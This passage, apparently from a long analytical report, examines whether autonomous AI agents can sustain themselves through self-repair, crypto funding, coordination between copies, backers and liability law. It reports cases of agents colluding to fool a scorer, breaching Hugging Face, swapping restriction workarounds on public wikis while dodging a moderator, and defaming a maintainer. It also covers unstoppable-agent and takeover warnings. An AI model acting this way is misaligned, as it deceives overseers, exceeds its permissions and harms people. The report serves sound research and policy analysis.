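An agent called Quinn had a fault it could not have repaired. It used Kimi K2.5 through the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot, whose service kept cutting off replies on politically sensitive subjects with the message "unknown error". When a researcher asked Quinn to help debug the error, Quinn went back to summarising the sensitive research and was cut off again. But its owner could have switched it to another model.

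The agents did solve some problems themselves. An agent called Mira could not download a research paper because the website blocked it as a bot. Mira identified the problem and described it to another agent, Doug, who suggested another address that worked. Ash and another agent, Flux, ended a pointless exchange of messages by themselves after about an hour, although a researcher had set it up to continue indefinitely.

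Another AI system can also provide outside help. While the researchers were setting up Ash's email, the coding assistant Cursor connected to Ash's machine and guided them through the permissions and mail tools. A backer may therefore not need to be a programmer. Someone who notices that the agent has stopped and still has its server password can ask an assistant to find the fault.

The study lasted two weeks, and its twenty participants were trying to break the agents, so it can't show how often an ordinary agent fails or recovers. Newer models would probably do better in Ash's situation, but not when the problem is a stopped timer.

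Longer deployments provide little evidence about self-repair. Masumori and colleagues improved their agents' software during the twelve-week OpenLife run, so the fact that no agent stopped permanently is weak evidence that they could repair themselves. Conway's Automaton lets an agent rewrite its own code, but nobody seems to have published how often the rewritten code worked.

### Spore.fun

Restarting an agent does little good if its opponents have learned to beat its code. The developers of Spore.fun, an experiment in breeding agents on a blockchain, faced this problem within weeks.

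Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed processors, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. Hu and Rong studied the agents over the following months for *Spore in the Wild* (2025), collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing payments on the blockchain and interviewing two of the core developers.

The crypto writer 0xjs lists the project's ten rules. Under these rules, only an AI may create an AI, and each agent must produce its own wealth. Successful agents may reproduce and pass on their traits with random changes, and failed agents must destroy themselves.

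Each agent funds itself with a cryptocurrency token that it issues on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can create one. It keeps 10% of the supply, posts on X to attract buyers, and uses its holdings to rent the sealed server it runs on. If the total supply reaches a value of $500,000, making the agent's share worth $50,000 on paper, the agent may reproduce. To fund a child, the parent sells a small part of its holdings, and the child gives it 5% of a new token in return. An agent that doesn't reach the threshold within a set period, such as 14 days, shuts itself down, and any remaining money goes into a common fund.

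The original agent had 13 descendants in four further generations.

| Generation | Agents | Children per agent in the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

On 18 May 2025, 144 days after the launch, only the original agent was still alive. Its tokens were worth a total of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

#### Who rewrote the launch procedure

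In his launch essay, *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?* (2024), Tong promised agents "completely free from human intervention" and compared watching them to watching an ant farm. Phala makes the same claim on its website. People could buy the tokens, talk to the agents on X and vote on proposals for their traits, but they were not supposed to change the code.

Trading bots known as snipers soon interfered with the launches. Wallets on a blockchain are public, so the bots watched for a parent that was about to pay for a child's launch. A new token on Pump.fun starts cheap and gets more expensive as people buy it, so the bots bought up the early supply in the same block of transactions as the launch. This left ordinary buyers with little and the child agent without a working market for its token.

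Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1". The label is confusing because the original agent survived and they count its children Adam and Eve as the second generation. They probably mean the first attempts to launch children.

The launch procedure then changed twice. The first patch spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one the snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers objected, and some compared it to a scam announced in advance. In the second version, the agent launched candidates at random times, watched who bought them and dropped any that looked suspicious. It published a token's address only once the buying looked genuine. All of this happened within about three months.

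The developers wrote both patches. Hu and Rong do not name individual programmers, but they class the patches as developer interventions and call them "crucial for the survival of subsequent generations". The agents are unlikely to have devised the patches themselves, although Hu and Rong elsewhere describe them as an evolutionary adaptation. Children inherited a file of settings, and random changes adjusted such things as how often an agent posted or how it worded its prompts. Changing those settings does not produce a new procedure for launching a token.

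Without help, the agents issued tokens, wrote posts, paid rent and started child agents when the rules allowed it. But when changes in their environment caused problems, humans worked out what was wrong and wrote new code. On the scale in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, the agents came close to level 3, where an agent can start copies of itself but still needs somebody to repair it.

Tong also wrote new rules for the two family lines after a developer proposed adding traits chosen by the community to the next generation. Adam posted that it wanted no such features in its children, while Eve welcomed them, even though the two had started with identical code. Tong based the rules on this difference. Adam's descendants would launch without protection against snipers, and Eve's would accept human proposals and follow fixed rules for spending their money. The preferences may have been the agents' own,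 but Tong decided how to put them into practice. The developers also kept a switch that could end any agent.

It is hard to say how much the patches extended the agents' lives because no comparison group kept the original procedure, so "crucial" is Hu and Rong's judgement. Fixing an agent's code also doesn't help it much if it then runs out of money. More children followed the repairs, but interest in such tokens fell, and every child was gone by May.

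Other projects have relied on people for this kind of defence. Virtuals, a platform for agent tokens, set aside about $12 million in tokens to fight snipers and tried making the first purchases itself. Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, then proposed further defences for the platform.

#### The survivor since May 2025

The last Spore.fun agent has not posted on X since January 2026, according to Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price*, a market data page. It had therefore posted for about a year. Its token reached a record low on 21 November 2026, and six days later CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* listed the total value at about $61,600. That is 99.92% below the peak of 1 January 2025, and about an eighth of what an agent once needed to reproduce.

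In May 2025 the agent's wallet held $114,072, close to a tenth of the total value of the agent's own token at the time, which suggests that most of the holding was in that token. If so, the same holding was worth about $6,000 in late November 2026, and it would have been hard to sell even for that much, since less than ten cents' worth of the token was traded in a day.

Nobody seems to have explained why the agent stopped posting. It may have run out of money, hit a fault that nobody fixed, or lost its X account, or its developers may have switched it off. It might also still be running without posting. The low price doesn't show that it ran out of money, because buyers would also lose interest in an agent that had stopped for some other reason. Nobody has got it posting again in the months since.

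### Emotet and Conficker

Language-model agents have run on the open internet for only a few years. Malware provides a much longer record of software that keeps running on people's machines against their wishes, both with and without someone to maintain it.

Emotet had active operators. It appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. Investigators counted about 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. On 27 January 2021, authorities from eight countries announced that they had taken control of its servers. They then sent the infected machines an update, which removed Emotet on 25 April.

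Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, when people sent out a new version through TrickBot, another criminal network that already had access to many computers. The old copies had not revived on their own. By March 2022 the new Emotet had infected about 130,000 machines, a twelfth of the earlier count. Its operators had lost their servers and nearly all their copies, but they still had the source code, their skills and their contacts. Emotet went quiet again in spring 2023.

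Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers by itself, appeared in November 2008. By January 2009, it had infected an estimated 9 million to 15 million machines. At first its operators, like Spore.fun's developers, rewrote its code in response to an opponent. Each copy looked for new instructions at 250 web addresses a day, so a group of companies and internet authorities began to register the addresses before the operators could. Within weeks the operators had released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day.

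The last new version of Conficker came out in April 2009, and then its operators fell silent, but it kept spreading. Microsoft found it on 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011, and estimates for 2015 and 2019 were between 400,000 and 500,000. If infections fell at a constant percentage rate from 9 million to 500,000 over ten years, they halved about every two and a half years.

Conficker lasted mainly because many computer owners never installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw it used, even though the fix came out a month before Conficker did. The worm could not adapt to infect newer systems, and each copy accepted only updates signed with the operators' secret key, so nobody else could improve it once they had gone. Hundreds of thousands of copies remained for years but no longer did anything useful for the people who had made them. An agent in a sealed processor could also be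 left with nobody able to improve it if the person with the update key abandons it.

Conficker declined over many years without its operators, while Emotet's operators brought it back after it was almost completely lost. Two cases aren't enough to tell how much of this difference was due to the operators. The programs also spread in different ways, and the police removed Emotet from infected machines, which nobody did on the same scale for Conficker.

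The comparison with agents also fails because agents cost more to run. Malware runs on hijacked machines and uses so little of their power that the owners may never notice. A language model needs expensive hardware or a provider that charges for every call. By the earlier figure, an idle agent that wakes every half hour costs $1.44 a day, so 500,000 of them would cost $720,000 a day. A copy of Conficker could stay on a forgotten office computer for ten years without any funding, while an abandoned agent usually stops when its credit runs out.

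Conficker also needed very little from the outside world. Its code kept working because the old Windows machines it survived on stayed the same. But an agent that calls a hosted model depends on a service that can change.

An agent could have an advantage over both Conficker and Emotet because a language model can write code. Conficker could not rewrite itself after its operators left. If an agent can still run, detect what has changed and test a fix, it could do some of the work that Emotet's operators did.

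## Coordination between copies

When a backer repairs one copy of an agent, the other copies keep the fault until somebody repairs them too. The copies' money, work and memory can diverge in the same way.

### What copies have to agree on

Suppose an agent runs as three copies that share a wallet with $100 in it. Two of them check the balance at the same moment and each orders an $80 server, so one payment fails. Both then answer the same customer. On Tuesday one copy learns that the customer has moved a deadline, while the others still work from Monday's notes. The third copy stops responding because it has lost its connection, so another copy takes over its job and invoices the customer. An hour later the third copy reconnects and sends a second invoice.

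To avoid this, the copies need rules about who may spend, who does which task, which version of the code and memory is current, and what to do when a copy goes missing. A backer can set all of these rules in a few lines of text. For example, the first copy pays the bills and the second deals with customers, every copy loads the first one's memory file at midnight, and nobody replaces a missing copy until it has been silent for a day. Other rules might work just as well, as long as all the copies follow the same ones, and a backer who controls their files can ensure this.

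The backer could also build such rules into the software at the start and then leave. For example, a payment program might accept orders from only one copy. But if that copy disappears and the rules don't name a replacement, none of the copies can make payments. A backer who stayed could quickly choose one, but copies without a backer have to agree on one themselves.

### When a line of copies persists

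*Self-Sovereign Agent* treats the copies as a lineage, which can continue even though every single copy eventually stops. Its condition for this is:

> rate at which new copies start > rate at which takedowns stop old ones

Suppose each copy starts a new one every 20 days on average, and hosts stop each copy after 25 days on average. That is 0.05 starts and 0.04 stops per copy per day, so the number of copies grows by about 1% a day and doubles in about 70 days. If hosts instead stop each copy after 16 days on average, the stop rate rises to 0.0625 per copy per day, and the number of copies halves about every 55 days.

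A lineage that meets the condition can still die out by chance while it is small. If starts and stops happen at random and independently, the chance that a lineage eventually dies out is the stop rate divided by the start rate, raised to the power of the number of copies it begins with. With the first set of numbers, that is 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 80%, for a single copy and about 11% for ten. A backer who launches ten copies at once therefore gets the lineage past its most dangerous stage. The backer can also restart the lineage from saved files after hosts have stopped every copy, which an unsupported lineage cannot do for itself.

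Only new copies that keep working help a lineage last, so a large number of short-lived ones, like Fortune Cat's child agents, adds little.

New copies also cost money. If a copy costs $15 a day to run and starts each child with $150, having one child every 20 days adds $7.50 a day, so the parent has to earn $22.50 a day. Sami earned far less than that, so for now, how often such a lineage started new copies would depend almost entirely on what a backer was willing to pay.

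### Three ways to hold the money

The three ways of dividing the copies' earnings in *Self-Sovereign Agent* give the person who launched them very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | What the backer controls | When one copy runs out of money |
|---|---|---|
| Separate wallets: each copy keeps what it earns | Neither the copies' money nor their income | It stops, unless another copy or a person sends it some |
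| Shared wallet: all copies pay into and draw on one wallet that the backer set up | The whole balance, so the backer can stop the copies or prevent new ones by withdrawing it | It lives on what the others have earned |
| Taxed wallet: each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a second one shared with the backer | The tax, but not the money a copy needs to run | It stops, unless the backer gives back some of the tax |

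Under the third arrangement, a copy pays only when its private balance passes a threshold. If the threshold is $450 (thirty days at $15 a day) and the tax is 20% of anything above it, a copy holding $600 would send $30 to the backer's wallet and keep $570. Similarly, each child in Spore.fun gave its parent 5% of its new token.

A shared wallet protects the copies against irregular income. The agent in the earlier example, with $150 and irregular $450 jobs, had a 72% chance of running out of money before its first job. If ten such copies pool their $1,500, their money still lasts only ten days, but any of the ten might find a job in that time. The chance that none does is about 4%. But if every copy holds the key to the shared wallet, a thief who gets the key from one copy can take all $1,500, rather than the $150 in a separate wallet.

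The choice of wallet affects only the money. A backer who rents the servers can switch off a copy no matter how much money is in its private wallet, and a backer who writes the updates can change the tax. But a copy that can rewrite its own code might stop paying the tax.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents organised themselves without a human coordinator. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstruct what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work, which the three researchers studied over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

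OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant each to work alone. An estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved the way the instructions require. Agents stuck on these looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some discovered that they could leave one another messages on an internal OpenAI system. The main message board filled up quickly, with 1,188 posts from 53 agents in its first three hours. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

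The agents wanted to fool the program that would score them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the answer improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. They had no easy way to find this out, because an agent stopped running once it submitted and couldn't report its result to the others.

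Their attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. They hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. About 700 of them took part on 11 July. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but very few held back.

#### How the agents organised themselves

Several agents became coordinators without being appointed. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

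The agents also developed rules about shared files. In one team, only a file's "owner" was supposed to change it. When a file disappeared and its owner didn't answer, a teammate with a backup checked how the team had handled an earlier absence. It then announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

Other cases went worse. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another told everyone to leave its work alone, but found that somebody had overwritten it. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unintended action. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking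 the signature.

Some agents ran experiments that could crash their own run or make them fail their exercise, because the results might help the others cheat. One agent with most of its budget left hesitated until others urged it to go ahead. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational."

#### How it ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents' control ended these runs, but they don't know what. Activity on the board had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of these agents thought the lockout was a temporary fault and waited. By the time of the lockout, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

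The messages outlasted the agents that wrote them, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted the signing scheme. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the system agents had written it on. It restarted the tests the next day, and within about 20 hours agents were exchanging messages again.

The incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can divide up work and replace a missing member without a human in charge, but weaker evidence that they did so efficiently. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well organised the agents under investigation were. About 95% of the agents under investigation ran on the same experimental OpenAI model, and one researcher said that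 agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases. Copies of a single agent would also have the advantage of a shared model, but not necessarily that of training to collaborate.

### Message boards on public wikis

Two months later, news reports revealed that OpenAI's agents had done something similar in public that spring. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives a total of 18,000 messages, posted over six weeks under 3,700 names the agents had chosen themselves. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

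The agents exchanged test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Ars Technica thought they were probably taking a test of hacking ability, but Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the test as web research. The title of one page they created mentions construction wages, which fits Willison's description better. If Willison is right, agents can organise themselves this way even when their task doesn't involve hacking.

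The wiki's only defence was a volunteer moderator, who first noticed the posts on 2 June. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. The agents noticed that the deletions ran in alphabetical order and made backup pages with names at the end of the alphabet. This was also a race between starts and takedowns, but of pages rather than copies of the agents. The agents could easily outpace one person because creating a wiki page, unlike starting a new copy of an agent, takes almost no resources.

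Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported on 10 September that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most had only a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed much of the activity. One was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008, according to Reuters. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki at that point. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects agents to find ways to communicate more often as they become more capable, and worries that this could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals of their own.

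#### Agents that did not have to survive

OpenAI supplied the compute and the model for both the wiki agents and the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so neither group had to keep itself running, split bills or manage shared funds. The agents had to agree on tasks, versions and missing members, but hardly at all on spending, which may be the hardest of the four to agree on when money is short.

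These agents weren't trying to survive, either. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, and some sacrificed their own runs to help others get one. The wiki agents tried to preserve their messages after a shutdown, which is very different from moving themselves to another machine. Agents that had to compete for the last $15 in a wallet might help each other less, but we can't tell from these incidents.

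### The AI Village

Since April 2025, the AI Village project has given models from several companies a computer each and a shared group chat. The staff set a new goal every one to four weeks and step in when agents get badly stuck or mislead outsiders.

In 2025, working as a group often made the Village's agents perform worse. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents agreed that the list existed, and they all wasted more than eight hours on it. The staff removed o3 after months of similar episodes. When the staff gave one of the Village's goals to a single agent, that agent was typically about as effective as the whole group.

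Newer models have made coordination easier. By the end of 2025, agents stayed on task longer and made up fewer nonexistent resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model that remained in AI Village, had once become convinced that it was trapped, and the staff had to fix its computer and talk to it. When something similar happened in 2026, the staff asked the other agents to help and let them take over Gemini's computer on request. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the recovery took nine minutes. The agents did the repair, but humans had noticed the problem and assigned it to them.

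People still had to correct some of the agents' joint decisions. In July 2026, AI Village's staff asked a group of agents that included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to train their own leader. The agents chose a model too small to find its way around the Village, and the staff had to suggest a more capable one, according to *AIs finetune their own leader*.

Better agents didn't make up for a smaller human audience either. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares two charity fundraisers. The 2025 agents raised about $2,000 with humans in the chat, while the stronger 2026 agents raised $510 in a chat closed to humans. The project mainly attributes the drop to having fewer people following along, since such people had made most of the 2025 donations. The novelty had also worn off.

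Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, doubts that better models alone will fix the remaining problems. Kozobarich watched the Village from outside as it grew to 27 agents. The agents wrote guides for newcomers but didn't point newcomers to them, and recorded lessons that they later had to learn again. They also came to treat agreement among several agents as evidence, even when all of them were repeating one agent's mistake.

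That can weaken a backer's authority. During a game, the agents voted out a colleague, Claude Code, after a technical failure made it look suspicious. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents did not reverse the vote, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed to have a technical problem. Agents could disregard a backer's order in the same way if it were only one more message in the chat. The backer would then have to correct the memory files directly.

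The Village may make coordination look harder than it would be for copies of one agent, because its members come from different companies and have different habits. The OpenAI agents, nearly all the same model, often understood each other's messages at once, even when the messages were too short for the investigators to follow without context. But identical copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, leaving no one in the group to disagree.

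### Copies that share a backer

A backer who gives ten copies of an agent the same orders, accounts and money makes them easier to coordinate, but also gives them a common way to fail. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of losing its server in a given month. If these losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same month is one in ten billion. But if one person pays for all ten servers, and there is a 2% chance each month that their card fails or they give up, the chance of losing all ten is at least 2%. An estimate of how long the agent will survive has to treat the loss of this backer as a single risk shared by all ten copies.

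The stop on 12 July 2026 shows how sudden such a loss can be. The eleven coordinators had different names and jobs, and other agents could have taken over from any one of them. But all eleven ran on OpenAI's machines, and they all stopped within the same few hours.

Separate wallets would keep one empty wallet from stopping all the copies. They would not help if one person rented all ten servers and the host closed that person's account, or if the backer installed a faulty update on every copy the same evening.

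## How a backer can be found, deterred or lost

A person who pays for all of an agent's servers also makes it vulnerable. Police can arrest that person, who also leaves records, owns assets a court can seize, responds to criticism and gets bored. An agent without a backer has none of these weaknesses, so a backer might shorten an agent's life rather than lengthen it.

Somebody can stop an agent through its backer only if they can reach the backer and the agent stops once the backer stops supporting it. An anonymous backer may be hard to find, even if the agent would stop within a day without them. Finding a famous backer may be easy, but they may have no way left to stop the agent.

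### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun used GitHub to offer a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, turned it down, partly because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers. The agent then looked Shambaugh up online and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February.

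Outsiders soon worked out what the agent was, but not who owned it. Willison (2026) noted the next day that it seemed to run on OpenClaw. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh found several social media pages connected with the agent, including one on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the agent's activity data from GitHub's public logs. The agent had been active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. No human keeps such hours, so it was probably acting without much help. The logs were less useful for finding its owner. Activity at certain hours can hint at a time zone, but the agent mostly responded to other people, so the pattern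 probably reflected when American users were awake.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. They described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

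The operator said they barely supervised the agent. Most of their messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported complaints, the operator told it to act more professionally. The file that defined the agent's character included instructions not to back down if it was right and not to let anyone bully it, but no instruction to attack people. The operator didn't know when some of those lines had appeared, and the agent may have written them itself.

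None of this is verified. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent.

The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the public reaction to switch it off. If so, the publicity at first helped keep the agent running. He then asked the operator to shut it down, and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account soon became inactive. Its last post was titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out".

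As far as is publicly known, nobody outside forced the operator to do anything. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt, and the AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown. Public pressure may have led the operator to stop running the agent, but they may have been planning to stop anyway.

### Records that only some people can read

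Before anyone claimed the agent, Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability" to the person behind it. That was true for the public, but the companies involved could probably see more. The model providers would have had a customer record, and so would the virtual machine's host if the operator rented the machine. Using several providers also put the operator's details in more companies' records.

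In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a company to identify an account holder. This takes time and money, and nobody seems to have tried it here. Such an order reveals only what the company knows, which may be no more than a false name.

A backer who stays involved keeps adding to these records. Suppose every month of paying bills and fixing faults gives investigators a 2% chance of identifying the backer. Over three years, the chance of being identified rises to about 52%. Somebody who launches an agent and never touches it again takes the 2% risk only once.

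Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners. Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers should require such tracing before harm forces courts to improvise. Srinivasan is mainly concerned with systems where one agent passes parts of a job to other companies' agents, so even a known owner may not be responsible for the step that went wrong. Tracing rules would help with careless owners like MJ Rathbun's operator, who might have registered the agent if the law had required it. They would help less with people who intend to break the law.

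### Who is liable for what an agent does

Neither the United States nor the European Union treats an AI agent as a legal person, so a victim has to sue a human or a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of common law that US judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

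In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by pointing to the system's autonomy. In California they can't, because section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it.

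Defamation is harder to prove. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states can't hold a publisher liable for defamation unless the publisher was at fault. MJ Rathbun's operator could say they never read the post. A victim could reply that it was careless to give an agent a combative character, tell it to answer critics without checking with the operator first, and then ignore it. Courts have had little chance to decide between these arguments.

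A victim may also be able to sue the company that made the AI. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss product liability claims against a chatbot's developers over a teenager's suicide. The judge did not decide whether the developers were liable.

The EU has no liability law specific to such agents either. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties for organisations that supply or use AI systems, but Article 2(10) exempts individuals from the duties of users if their use is purely personal and non-professional, which would cover many hobbyists. A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier for victims to sue, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

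The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not reputational harm, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A private person who runs an agent and sells nothing would rarely count as a manufacturer.

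Victims therefore mostly depend on national law. Under Section 823 of the German Civil Code, for example, anyone who unlawfully harms another person's protected rights, on purpose or through negligence, must compensate them. A German court would ask whether the backer took reasonable care, much as an American court would.

In both places, the obvious person to sue is whoever launched and runs the agent. Someone who once sent it $20 faces much less legal risk.

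#### The objection that there may be no owner to sue

*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that liability is unlikely to deter people from launching such agents, because deterrence requires an identifiable owner who remains accountable. An agent might keep running after its owner is no longer involved, and someone who launches one as an experiment, out of ideology or to do harm may not care about the legal risk, especially if launching is cheap. The paper concludes that regulation will reduce launches by law-abiding people but will not prevent launches by others.

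This objection is strong when the launcher has left, but weaker when the agent still needs its backer, because the backer has to keep taking the risk for as long as the agent runs. An agent that earns 61 cents a day and costs $15 can't run for long after a cautious backer stops paying. The law may therefore have more effect on how long people support agents than on whether they launch them.

The paper suggests acting against the agent's money as well as its owner. A court could freeze or seize the agent's funds, and people who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it would remain liable, particularly if they left out required safeguards. The law might also give an agent a limited legal identity, so victims could sue it and regulators could require it to carry insurance. The paper warns that full legal personhood could let people escape liability by making an agent do the harm and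 then blaming it.

### Backers who change their minds, lose interest or die

A backer can also stop without legal pressure, because friends object, an employer finds out, or the project becomes dull. How easily this happens depends on the backer's motives. For example, a scandal won't deter an artist who wanted to cause one.

Publicity can also bring in new supporters. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took MJ Rathbun's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. Within two hours of the story spreading, somebody had created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token. Shambaugh thinks the creators were probably opportunists with no connection to the operator, and there is no evidence that any of the money reached the agent. But strangers' enthusiasm for a token had made Truth Terminal rich two years earlier, so publicity meant to shame one backer could attract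 several more.

An agent with more backers is harder to stop this way. Suppose three people each have a copy of the agent's files and enough money to run it, and each has a 30% chance of giving up or getting arrested in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 2.7%. They are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because one arrest may frighten the other two into giving up.

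*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers what happens to an agent on a blockchain when its owner dies, loses the keys or belongs to an organisation whose members have drifted apart. The agent keeps running, because a blockchain can't distinguish a dead owner from one who is asleep, and nobody notices or corrects changes in its behaviour. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild.

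Hu and Fangting's paper is a work of speculative design about an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then look for ways around the standard, with language models helping on both sides. A thief could take over agents by bribing witnesses to declare their living owner dead. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it and in effect inherits itself. They find no final version of the rules that would prevent this, because each stronger check that someone is human makes a convincing fake more valuable.

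They also write that such an agent cannot die, only go bankrupt, and that anyone could revive it decades later by adding money to its wallet. This is plausible for a program stored entirely on a blockchain, but much less so for an agent that keeps its memory on a rented server and calls a hosted model. The host may delete the agent's files when payments stop, and the provider may have retired the model by then.

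### Launching an agent and letting go

A launcher can also give up control on purpose. An agent inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described earlier, can create the key to its own wallet there. Nobody else, including the launcher, can read that key or spend the money. If the launcher also gives up the key for software updates, they can no longer change the agent's instructions. A court could still order the launcher to stop the agent, but the launcher would be no more able to do so than anyone else.

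A sealed processor still needs somebody to keep it switched on, and the company that owns it can unplug it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that blockchains are better at keeping a program available because many independent computers run it at once. The processor's seal is secure only if the manufacturer kept no copy of the key and the hardware has no serious flaws.

Running the whole agent on a blockchain would avoid depending on a single machine, but every computer in the network would have to repeat every calculation, which is far too expensive for a language model. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent tied more closely to a blockchain than most. Its model has 416 weights, compared with 27 billion in the smallest language model priced earlier, and all 416 are calculated from the agent's secret key. The model runs on an ordinary computer, and the blockchain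 checks a proof of each step. If somebody substitutes different weights, the blockchain rejects the next step.

In one version, the agent also pays a small charge for every step and cannot advance once its balance reaches zero. It ran on a test network for 2.36 days, during which its host computer had to resume the run twice. The design prevents an impostor from taking the agent's place, but Suzuki says the operator of the host computer can still halt or seize the agent.

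#### The IC3 warning

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at several universities. In the June announcement (University of Bern, 2026), co-editor Ari Juels compared carelessly combining AI and cryptocurrency to "soldering Jell-O".

The survey warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have their own wallets and social media accounts. Somebody could release one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service could escape and copy itself. The harm could be severe even if the agent's original purpose was harmless, because collecting resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.

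The survey notes that an ordinary platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised system has nobody in charge to do either. A bad reputation offers little protection because an agent gets one only after doing harm. The survey therefore suggests building limits into the payment systems, such as spending caps and automatic halts when an agent spends unusually fast. It leaves open how anyone could reliably detect such agents and shut them down.

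The survey's conclusion that current models cannot yet copy themselves to outside machines rests on RepliBench, which dates from 2025. Air and colleagues published more recent and less reassuring self-replication results in May 2026. But the warning leaves largely open who would pay for the agent's compute, and most of the agents described so far have struggled to pay for their own.

### Tornado Cash

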